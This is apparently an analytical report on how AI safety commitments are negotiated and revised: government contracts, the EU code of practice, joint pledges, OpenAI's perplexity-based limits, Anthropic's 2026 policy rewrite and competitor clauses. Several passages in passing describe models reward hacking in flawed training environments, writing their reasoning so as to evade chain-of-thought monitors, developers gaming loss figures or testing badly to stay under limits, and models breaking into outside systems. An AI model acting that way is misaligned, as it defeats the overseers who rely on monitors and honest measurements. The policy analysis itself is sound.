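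Simple bargaining theory would predict a compromise, since both sides stood to lose if the talks failed, but each was also thinking about later negotiations. Other governments could have expected the same concessions if Anthropic had given way, and other suppliers might have asked for a veto of their own if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits under public pressure.

### What gives each side its bargaining power

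Each side's bargaining position depends first on what it can do if the talks fail. The Pentagon could turn to OpenAI and others. Anthropic had a large commercial business, and its share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, about 400 times the value of the Pentagon contract. A small firm that sold mainly to the military would have found it much harder to refuse.

In most contract disputes, a supplier that refuses new terms loses only the contract, but the supply chain designation added to Anthropic's losses. Anthropic estimates that its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in missed business and harmed its reputation, Adevărul reports. No court has confirmed the figure, but even $2 billion would be ten times the contract's value.

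Such a threat means a company must value a safety limit more highly to justify keeping it. Let C be what the contract is worth to the company, X the value of the other business it would lose if the government excluded it, and p the chance that the government does so. Without the threat, the company should refuse if it values the limit at more than C. The threat raises that threshold to C + pX. If C is $200 million, X is $2 billion and p is one half, the threshold rises from $200 million to $1.2 billion.

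Lin's ruling in August reduced p for every supplier, and the Washington ruling in September increased it again. Anthropic's petition similarly argues that the decision exposes US firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The effect will be hard to observe, because a supplier that gives in early will probably never appear in court.

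In May, a company that refused to renegotiate its testing agreement seemed to risk little more than official displeasure. After the export controls in June, it also had to consider that the government could take a model off the market. The agreements are still legally voluntary, but refusing one may now be riskier.

Secrecy also affects the bargaining, because a government that negotiates privately with five developers can tell each that the others have accepted a term, and none can easily check. Published terms would give companies a precedent to cite. The next supplier that wants limits on surveillance, for example, could cite OpenAI's summary. But publicity can also make compromise harder, as it did once Anthropic and the Pentagon had announced their positions and neither could move without appearing to give in.

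### Terms to settle before investing

The developer in the example has most of its bargaining power before it adapts the agent, so that is when it should agree with the ministry on how to handle later changes. It could ask the ministry to pay for the adaptation in stages. If the ministry had already paid $6 million of the $8 million when it demanded the monitor's removal, the developer would risk only the last $2 million by refusing. Since it could still earn $1 million elsewhere, it would now reject any change that did more than $1 million of harm.

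The contract could also keep the old terms in force during a renegotiation and let either side leave with six months' notice. The notice period would protect the ministry from losing the agent during an operation, and the developer from a sudden demand to remove the monitor. The two sides could choose an arbiter with security clearance, employed by neither, to rule on disputed uses, and agree in advance on what the agent may do until the arbiter decides.

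No contract term would reliably have protected Anthropic from the designation, because the government's power to make it came from a statute. Only Congress or the courts can restrict that power. A developer can limit its exposure by keeping any one government's share of its business small, but this is easier for Anthropic than for a start-up with one large customer.

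## Changing a standard that many companies share

Two parties can change their agreement once both accept the new terms. When sixteen companies have signed the same text, someone has to draft the change, and the group needs rules for who must accept it and what happens to companies that refuse.

Companies that share a standard can require everyone's consent to change it, let a large majority decide for all, or offer a new text that each company may sign or not. Requiring everyone's consent gives each company a veto. Suppose each has a 90 percent chance of accepting a sensible change, independently of the others. Six companies would then all accept it about 53 percent of the time (0.9^6), and sixteen only about 19 percent of the time (0.9^16). If twelve of the sixteen were enough, the change would pass about 98 percent of the time. In practice, companies watch one another, so their answers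 aren't independent, but a veto still becomes a bigger obstacle as a group grows.

No company can veto a change made by offering a new text for signature, because the change applies only to companies that choose to sign. But companies can then have different obligations under a standard with the same name. The EU chose this method for its code of practice.

### How the EU revises its code of practice

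A revision starts with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The Commission has committed the office to reviewing the code at least every two years. The code came out on 10 July 2025, so the first review is due by July 2027 if the period runs from publication. The office can also propose an update sooner, in response to new technology, changing risks or experience with the AI Act.

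Between reviews, the office can issue guidance on the concepts in the code. This is much faster than rewriting the code, and the guidance applies to every signatory at once. The office could, for example, advise that letting an agent work overnight without supervision counts as a material change in how people use a model. A signatory that disagreed could withdraw from the code, but it would have no new text to reject. In February 2026, the office also announced a Signatory Taskforce to help companies apply the code consistently, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

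If guidance isn't enough, somebody has to redraft the code. OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026) describes the drafting of the first version, which the AI Office coordinated and which involved more than 1,000 stakeholders, including developers, academics and civil society groups. Drafting began in November 2024 and was due to finish in May 2025, but it ran about two months late. Repeating that process at every review would take up about a third of each two-year cycle. The Commission has said that the AI Office may propose a streamlined procedure, which would save time but might give fewer outsiders a say.

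The office then sends the updated text to the signatories and invites them to sign it. A company that signed the 2025 code hasn't agreed in advance to its replacement. It can sign or decline the update, and it can withdraw from the code at any time. A company can also opt out of particular chapters, but then it can't use the code to show compliance on the subjects they cover. In 2025, Meta declined to sign the code and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

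The Commission suggests that companies outside the code compare their own measures with it, so a company that refused a new rule on overnight agents might still have to explain why its own precautions were as good.

### Companies on different versions

In its published answers, the Commission does not say what happens to a company that signed the 2025 text but declines to sign its successor. The company might be able to keep relying on the old text, or the AI Office might decide that the old text no longer shows compliance. This decision will largely determine how much pressure companies feel to sign an update.

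Suppose a 2027 update to the EU code requires developers to test the automated monitor of any agent that works unattended. Four companies sell coding agents that run overnight. One signs the update, one stays with the 2025 text, one withdraws from the safety chapter but keeps the other chapters, and one has never signed anything. The first three can truthfully tell a customer that they have signed the code, but only the first has promised to test its monitor.

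The AI Office publishes a list of signatories. If the code is updated, the list would need to show which version and chapters each company has accepted. A signature doesn't prove that a company has already put the measures in place. With the first version, the office accepted that companies might need time to implement everything and treated them as acting in good faith in the meantime. The same leniency would be reasonable after an update if it had an end date.

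ISO has a better process for changing a shared standard. ISO/IEC 42001 has no signatories. National standards bodies vote on the text, and the same new edition applies to all of them, including those that voted against it. These bodies also decide at least every five years whether to confirm, revise or withdraw a standard. ISO/IEC 42001 was published in December 2023, so its review is due by the end of 2028, though they can start a revision sooner.

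A revised draft needs the support of two thirds of the participating national members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. If only participating members vote, the limit on votes against is harder to meet. With 40 votes, 11 countries could block a draft that the other 29 supported, but one country alone could not.

Organisations certified under an old edition of a standard usually get a fixed period to move to the new one. ISO and IEC revised their information security standard, ISO/IEC 27001, in 2022, and certified organisations had until 31 October 2025 to switch before their old certificates ended.

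This procedure would be too slow for a capability threshold. Anthropic's policy reached version 3.4 in less time than an ISO standard might wait for its first review. Slow reviews can work for ISO/IEC 42001 because it mainly covers roles, procedures and audits, which change less than models do.

### What the joint pledges provide

The main joint pledges have no comparable procedure. The table compares their wording on four points.

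| | White House, July 2023 | White House, September 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More powerful than the current industry frontier | More powerful than the company's own best model | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced | "Frontier models", undefined |
| Changing the common text | No clause | No clause | No clause, but companies may change their own approaches and must explain why | No clause, but signatories will meet to set standards |
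| Expiry | When regulations cover substantially the same issues | The same | No clause | No clause |
| Exit | No clause | No clause | No clause | No clause |

Seven companies signed the July 2023 commitments, which OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces. Commitments about particular models covered only those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text listed GPT-4, Claude 2 and three other released models as examples of that frontier. The US think tank CNAS (2023) noted that this left out any new model only as capable as GPT-4, and apparently narrower systems too.

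The word "current" also has two possible meanings. If it means July 2023, a model released in 2026 could be far behind its rivals and still be covered, because it would surpass GPT-4. If it means the time of release, only a new industry leader is covered, and a company that always came second would never have to do the promised testing.

Two months later, the White House wrote a different scope for eight new signatories, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) applies the model-specific promises to models that surpass the company's own best. This makes more sense for a company that may never lead the industry. Another change slightly weakened the testing promise by requiring the new signatories to pay attention to the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Neither text applies the September wording to the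 first seven companies, so the White House had in effect amended the pledge by creating a second version for newcomers.

Under both texts, companies intend the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". This condition has no date, and neither text names anyone to decide when it has been met. The texts also don't specify whether a Californian or European law counts, or whether one commitment can lapse while the others continue. By 2026, a signatory could have argued in good faith that the pledge was over, partly over or still in force.

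The scope of the Seoul pledge changes as the most advanced models improve. The pledge defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, according to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*. Nobody has to replace a list of old models, and a company that only matches the leader is covered. But a model can fall out of scope while people are still using it, because a rival releases a better one. If a developer launched its overnight agent on last year's model, the pledge might no longer apply.

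Since Seoul, companies have mainly made changes to their own frameworks. The UK government's page for the pledge records one update, in February 2025, which only added organisations. In the same month, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) described the company's progress before the Paris summit. Updates like this inform the public about one company's progress, but they don't give the signatories a way to agree that the common text needs changing.

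The heads or presidents of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. They agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls, a team that tests those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Executives from Microsoft, AMD and Palantir, and Amazon's founder, attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord creates no legal duty, so those who didn't sign faced no formal penalty. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei was more cautious, calling it only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

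The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes wording that allows for later laws but contains no terms on amendment, expiry or exit. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices", which could add a great deal or nothing to the one-page text. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories have no common auditor and no single method of testing. The quoted terms also don't settle whether the companies will decide by consensus or by vote, or whether a company that loses a vote must comply.

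Each pledge would apply differently to the overnight agent. The testing promised in 2023 applies to major public releases of new models, so a new product using the same model wouldn't require it. The Seoul pledge requires risk assessments to consider the deployment context, if the model still counts as frontier AI. The accord requires controls throughout deployment, but each company chooses its own.

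### Whether companies kept the 2023 pledge

A group needs to know whether its members follow a shared standard before it can tell whether the standard needs changing. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find this out for the 2023 pledge in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scoring all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024.

The research team divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using words from the pledge. They looked for evidence in what each company had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements. A company got a point only if its public documents showed that it had met the indicator.

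The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent), and Apple lowest, with 4 (13 percent). The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed in September. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, with 11 scoring zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be quite different from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Other scores are probably too generous. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92 percent, partly because companies that made no such models got the points automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave Meta a point for protecting children because it works with child safety groups, even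 though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study also doesn't show whether companies did any of this because of the pledge.

The two researchers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, about a quarter, and vague wording was a main cause. This makes the pledge hard to amend. If two people with the same documents can't agree on whether a company "advances privacy", the signatories can't tell whether the rule is failing because it is badly designed or because companies ignore it. Wang and colleagues recommend precise commitments, tailored to each kind of company, with evidence that the public can check. They suggest that each company publish a report on its actions six months after signing. The signatories could also discuss these reports when they next review the text.

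### OpenAI's proposal for a shared limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a much more precise commitment in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would agree on common limits, defined partly by perplexity, and promise not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, connected the idea to the White House accord's promise to set standards together, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

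Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads the text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and gives a probability p to each token that actually comes next. Over N tokens, the log-perplexity, also called the loss, is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

and perplexity is e^L. A better model gives higher probabilities to the right tokens and has a lower loss. A limit on capability is therefore a minimum loss, and a developer would promise not to go below it.

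OpenAI measured its models' loss on its own internal code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability (geometric mean) that a model gives to the right token is e^−L, where L is the loss, or about 37, 40 and 47 percent for these three models. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability is about 50 percent, but doesn't know what they will be.

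That uncertainty is his best argument for the measure. A test of particular skills can't detect an ability nobody thought to look for, and it stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. Researchers have used perplexity since GPT-2, and it has kept improving as new abilities appeared. It also has an advantage over computing power, the usual alternative. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by Mowshowitz, quotes a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus and notes that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on computing power wouldn't account for that progress, but perplexity would reflect it when it came from better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

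On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, broadened the idea into a proposal for limits on superintelligence. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the limits could change as safeguards and human abilities improve, and that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

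Pachocki's proposal still lacks the terms that companies would find hardest to agree on. He did not specify the first limit or its starting date. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), which cites Reuters, the proposal also doesn't define the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Rivals such as Google, Meta and xAI would have to accept the same measurements and restrictions, according to the article.

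### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic replied within two weeks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the company's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published its loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for finished models. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

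| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A minimum loss of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity doesn't measure advances outside pretraining. He thinks a model gets its abilities from pretraining and that later training brings them out. On that view, GPT-4.5's score reflects only how much of its ability OpenAI had brought out, and the same model with more reinforcement learning might have overtaken o3. Even so, three models with almost the same loss differed by 22 points, so models could still improve a great deal through later training under a limit on loss.

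Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game the measure. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he thinks that changes in training could make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. The loss per token also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.76 on a text of 1,000 tokens, for a total of 760. If another model predicts the whole text equally well but divides it into 900 longer tokens, its loss is 760/900, or 0.84. The second model would appear to be safely above a limit of 0.80.

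Developers could fix this problem by dividing the total by the number of characters, which is the same for every model. Choosing the text is harder, because companies train on different data, and a company whose training data resembled the test text would get a lower loss. OpenAI's internal code is unsuitable as a shared test because OpenAI wouldn't want to give it to rivals. An outside body could hold a fresh collection of text and test every company's models on it, but the companies would have to trust that body with their unreleased models.

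The third objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. A model can learn to earn rewards in ways its developers didn't intend, especially if its training environments are flawed. Anthropic has thousands of these environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen limit could therefore make models more dangerous even if every company complied.

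Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also proposes outside auditors based inside companies and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. Pachocki had proposed "perplexity and other measurements", so their positions are closer than their articles may suggest. They disagree mainly about how much a standard should rely on loss.

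### Measures that survive a change in method

Developers have already changed their methods enough to make two measures, training compute and loss, unreliable. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 computing operations in training, the threshold at which California's Senate Bill 53 begins to treat a model as a frontier model. A pledge with the same threshold would leave out most of a leading company's new models. Loss would have been misleading in a different period. Mowshowitz points out that it barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while later training made OpenAI's models far more capable. Loss then began to fall quickly again.

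A company with its own framework can replace an outdated measure at its next board meeting, but a group of companies has to negotiate the replacement, and any member that benefits from the old measure has a reason to delay. A shared standard therefore needs a measure that will last longer, or at least a way to detect when the measure stops working.

Using two measures and stopping when a model crosses either limit would help. A rule with a minimum loss of 0.88 and a maximum capability score of 145 would have stopped both GPT-4.5 and o3. A developer that distorted its loss figure would still have to stop if the capability score passed its limit. The developer might try to keep that score down by testing the model badly, so outside testers would need access to the model. The rule would also stop more models that turned out to be harmless.

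The milestones for raising a limit can go out of date too. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes as it works. Kaplan acknowledges that stronger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes when asked. If the milestone were a high score on monitoring written reasoning, developers might reach it just as that reasoning became less informative. A better milestone would be the share of planted harmful actions that the developer catches, by whatever method.

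Loss and general capability scores also fail to reflect changes in use, because they describe the model and not what people do with it. The coding assistant and the overnight agent have the same model and the same loss, so the agent would pass any limit on loss that the assistant passed. The rate at which harmful actions get past the monitor in a night's work would reflect the difference, and would remain meaningful if the developer changed the model, the tools or the training method. This rate is harder to compare between companies, since their agents do different work. The signatories could put the maximum acceptable rate in the common text and the test tasks in an annex, with a date each year on which they must replace or confirm the tasks.

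## Clauses that tie a company's safety standard to what rivals do

Without an agreed limit, each company must decide how strict to be. Some companies' safety frameworks include a competitor clause, which lets or requires the company to change its safeguards according to what rivals do.

Rivals are part of a system's deployment context, so a change in their behaviour can cause context drift. Suppose the overnight agent refuses to write malicious software. As long as every comparable agent also refuses, this safeguard keeps most criminals from getting that help. If a rival starts selling an equally capable agent that doesn't refuse, criminals can switch to it, and the safeguard prevents less harm.

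This reasoning applies to misuse but much less to accidents. If a company's agent deletes a customer's database, the customer loses just as much whether or not rivals' agents make the same mistake. A company that cites its rivals to justify weaker safeguards should therefore specify which kind of harm it means.

Competition can also make a company lose more customers over a safeguard, because they may leave for a faster or more obliging product. The company may have to take that loss into account, but it isn't evidence that the safeguard has become less useful.

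### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies sell overnight agents under the same standard, which requires a monitor that blocks harmful actions but slows the agent down. Each company decides whether to keep or relax the standard without knowing what the other will do. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each company, counting profit, reputation and the risk of a disaster. The first company's number is listed first.

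| | Rival keeps | Rival relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Company relaxes | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both companies do best if both keep the standard, which gives each a payoff of 4. If both relax it, each gets 2. If only one relaxes it, that company gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Let q be the chance that the rival keeps the standard. The average payoff is then 4q for keeping it and 3q + 2(1 − q), or q + 2, for relaxing it. Keeping the standard is at least as good as relaxing it only if q is at least two thirds. A company that sees a 60 percent chance of its rival keeping the standard will therefore relax its own, even though it would prefer both to keep it.

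The lone relaxer's payoff could also be 5 instead of 3, for example, if the first company to sell an unmonitored agent wins most of the market. Relaxing is then worth 5q + 2(1 − q), or 3q + 2, which is more than 4q for any possible q. Reassurance no longer solves the game, because a company will relax even if it is certain its rival won't. Both companies therefore end up with 2 instead of 4.

A matching clause can give a rival a reason to keep its safety standard. The company promises to keep the standard as long as its rival does, and to relax it if the rival relaxes. If the company can see what the rival does and respond at once, the rival can no longer be the only one to relax. The rival's payoff would be 2 if both relaxed and 4 if both kept the standard, so it keeps the standard.

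This depends on the company noticing when a rival relaxes its standard. Let v be the chance that it notices in time to respond. A rival that relaxes then gets 2v + 5(1 − v), or 5 − 3v, which is no better than 4 if v is at least one third. False alarms also weaken the clause. If the company notices half of all relaxations, a rival that relaxes gets 3.5. A rival that keeps the standard gets 4 unless a false alarm reduces its payoff to zero, so the clause no longer deters relaxing once the chance of a false alarm exceeds one in eight.

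A company can buy a subscription to a rival's agent and check whether it asks for confirmation. It usually can't observe how the rival protects its model weights or monitors the agents it uses internally. Matching rivals is therefore far more practical for product features than for internal security. Where a company can't see what its rivals do, the clause's default matters most. The company can either stay strict until it has evidence that a rival is careless or stay less strict until it has evidence that rivals are careful.

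### From loosening clauses to tightening ones

At first, in a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic said it would judge its models' risk without counting the effects of other companies' language models, because a rival's dangerous model would not make a dangerous Anthropic model acceptable. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then substantially loosen its restrictions, but only in consultation with governments, and it would make its case publicly as far as possible.

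GovAI notes that the second version of the policy, in October 2024, broadened this exception. By the May 2025 text, an ordinary competitor was enough to trigger it. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer had passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and seriously endangered the world. It reasoned that it would then add only a little to the total risk. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

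OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a similar clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and find that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

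The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because several companies could each meet it while together adding much more risk. Suppose one reckless developer has raised the yearly chance of a disaster to 10 percent, and four others respond by weakening their safeguards, each adding half a percentage point. Each can call its addition small, but together they add two points. The last condition offers better protection, since it stops OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the level of the worst developer's.

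Anthropic's current policy has three commitments that depend on what competitors do, all of which can only raise safeguards. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automated research.

| Clause | When it applies | Direction | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state | Down | Consult governments and publish its case where possible |
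| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Down | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for US regulation |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Down, with a limit | Meet the four conditions |
| Anthropic, 2026: clear lead | It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no rival soon will | Up | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or loses its lead |
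| Anthropic, 2026: careful rivals | Strong evidence shows that every rival at this level can make such an argument | Up | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does |
| Anthropic, 2026: better safeguard | Strong evidence shows that a rival has a much better safeguard, available at similar or lower cost | Up | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

In every case, the company itself judges the facts about its rivals. At OpenAI, the leadership makes the final decision. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often not have enough information to know whether one of its scenarios applies, and will have to use its best judgement.

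Under the 2025 clause, a company that knew nothing about its rivals had no grounds to lower its safeguards, whereas under the 2026 commitments it has no obligation to raise them. GovAI describes this as a change of baseline, from a high level that Anthropic might lower to a lower level that it might raise.

The three scenarios also omit the case that Mowshowitz considers most likely, in which a close competitor has weaker safeguards. Anthropic can then argue that its own models add little to the risk that others already create. If Anthropic relies partly on this argument when the risk across the industry is high, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors' in its risk report and explain the benefits of going ahead. It must also list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it might pause in cases that the three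 commitments don't cover. By July, it had changed the wording to say that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

The omission began to matter in November, when Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold for automated research. OpenAI released a model that month that it rates High for AI self-improvement, so Anthropic is unlikely to have clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It would also struggle to show that every competitor has catastrophic risk under control, after a year in which several developers' models broke into outside systems. On the public evidence, neither commitment that would require a delay seems to apply.

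### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's present commitments date from 24 February 2026, when it replaced its earlier policy. It had described that policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If Anthropic couldn't put the required safeguards in place immediately, the policy let it use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those weren't possible either, Anthropic would withdraw the model from users or delete its weights, depending on which safeguard was missing. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the company's security was good enough.

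The rewrite removed Anthropic's commitment to pause regardless of what rivals did. Anthropic also stopped promising to protect its most advanced models against theft by governments, and now only recommends that level of security for the whole industry. It removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks, dropped the requirement for exercises that prepare the company for events such as a pause in training, and replaced its two thresholds for automated research with one. Its announcement did not mention every change.

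Anthropic kept its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. They include automated filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and security designed to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing model weights. The company also kept its Responsible Scaling Officer, its yearly outside review and a channel for staff to report breaches.

The main additions were the regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The roadmap is a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on but that are not hard commitments. One goal is to have, by January 2027, an internal testing method that beats the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for finding ways around its safeguards.

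Anthropic mainly argued that total risk depends on every developer. If it paused alone, less careful companies could set the pace of development, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also said that, under its old approach, it had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. It could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't use those tests to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Meanwhile, US politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth and away from regulation.

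Some of the higher requirements were also more than any single company could meet alone. Anthropic cites a finding by RAND, a US think tank, that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

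Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks the old approach was a mistake even apart from competitive pressure. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he argues that nobody knows enough about future AI to choose binding commitments well, so a company will regret some of them. He prefers ambitious goals. Another argument for the rewrite, which GovAI also reports, is that the old policy discouraged honesty. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold could force a company to pause, its staff have a strong reason to find that the model hasn't.

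Later events partly support the argument about honesty. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4.6 below a threshold under the old rules, despite its doubts, but later declared under the new rules that a much higher threshold had been met. The new rules' milder consequences may have made that declaration easier. But Anthropic made it in a securities filing, so its duties to investors may have mattered as much.

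Anthropic credits its old, stricter policy with pushing it to build better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content, which it needed before it could release certain models. A company that misses a roadmap goal can still release its models and risks only embarrassment.

### Does the collective-action argument justify the change?

The game shows why Anthropic might not want to keep a strict standard alone. If its rivals were likely to relax their standards, or would gain a great deal by relaxing first, Anthropic would fall behind without making the world safer. But this is not enough to support the argument, because the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival behaved recklessly.

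The old clause did not permit Anthropic to cross a threshold first without the required safeguards. Mowshowitz objects that the new policy does permit this, unless Anthropic has a clear lead or all its rivals are careful. The collective-action argument partly supports this extra freedom, since a developer that waits for a rival to cross first may lose its lead. The argument also requires Anthropic to be right that it will do more good by staying in front than its own models will do harm, and every developer has a commercial interest in believing that about itself.

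GovAI compares three options that Anthropic had. It could keep the commitment, pause when necessary, and fall behind. It could keep the commitment and use the clause that let it lower its safeguards, but it would then have a reason to understate how much its own models added to the risk. Or it could openly drop the commitment and offer more transparency instead. GovAI prefers the third option, though it is a fairly close call, because the current policy also lets Anthropic argue that its own contribution to the risk is small. Approval by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust makes that argument harder to abuse but leaves the judgement with bodies connected to the company.

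The rewrite could also make rivals less willing to cooperate. In the first version of the game, a company that thinks its rival has a 70 percent chance of keeping the standard will keep it too. If the rival then announces that it won't keep the standard alone, and the company's estimate falls to 60 percent, the company will relax its own standard. GovAI worried in March that other companies might cite the rewrite to weaken their commitments without adding any transparency. That prediction would be hard to confirm, since a company that weakens its framework can usually give other reasons.

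Cooperation looks less hopeless than it did in February. OpenAI has paused some training and proposed shared limits, and Anthropic has offered to work on the measurements. OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks and followed an embarrassing incident, so it is weak evidence about what the company would do in a close race, but it counts against the assumption that rivals will never slow down.

If Anthropic is right that no company can solve the problem alone, it has a strong reason to campaign for regulation. In March, GovAI thought Anthropic's efforts fell short of what this argument required. GovAI also thought Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its roadmap goals, and competition doesn't explain why those were missing.

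### Did people rely on the old promise?

Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic was right to admit it would not keep its commitments rather than break them quietly. He still thinks it broke promises people had relied on and should face consequences for that. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also wants the company held to account.

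Anthropic committed in writing in 2023 to pause whenever its ability to build more capable models exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. It also reserved the right to change the policy, though it expected most updates to be "incremental". A careful reader could have foreseen changes but would not have expected Anthropic to drop its central promise in a single revision.

Employees made the promise sound firmer. In exchanges that Mowshowitz collected, Habryka says Anthropic staff told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, once scolded a critic for claiming the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger has since explained that he meant the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move.

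Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, says Anthropic and its staff used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more willing to regulate. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, concedes that the company's early text and many employees' statements, including some of his own, presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they proved to be, and that this deserves criticism. He thinks the policy played some role in recruitment, but less than a separate impression that Anthropic would not push AI capabilities forward. He disputes the claim about regulation, saying the commitments were meant to show that such rules could work and make it easier to put them into law.

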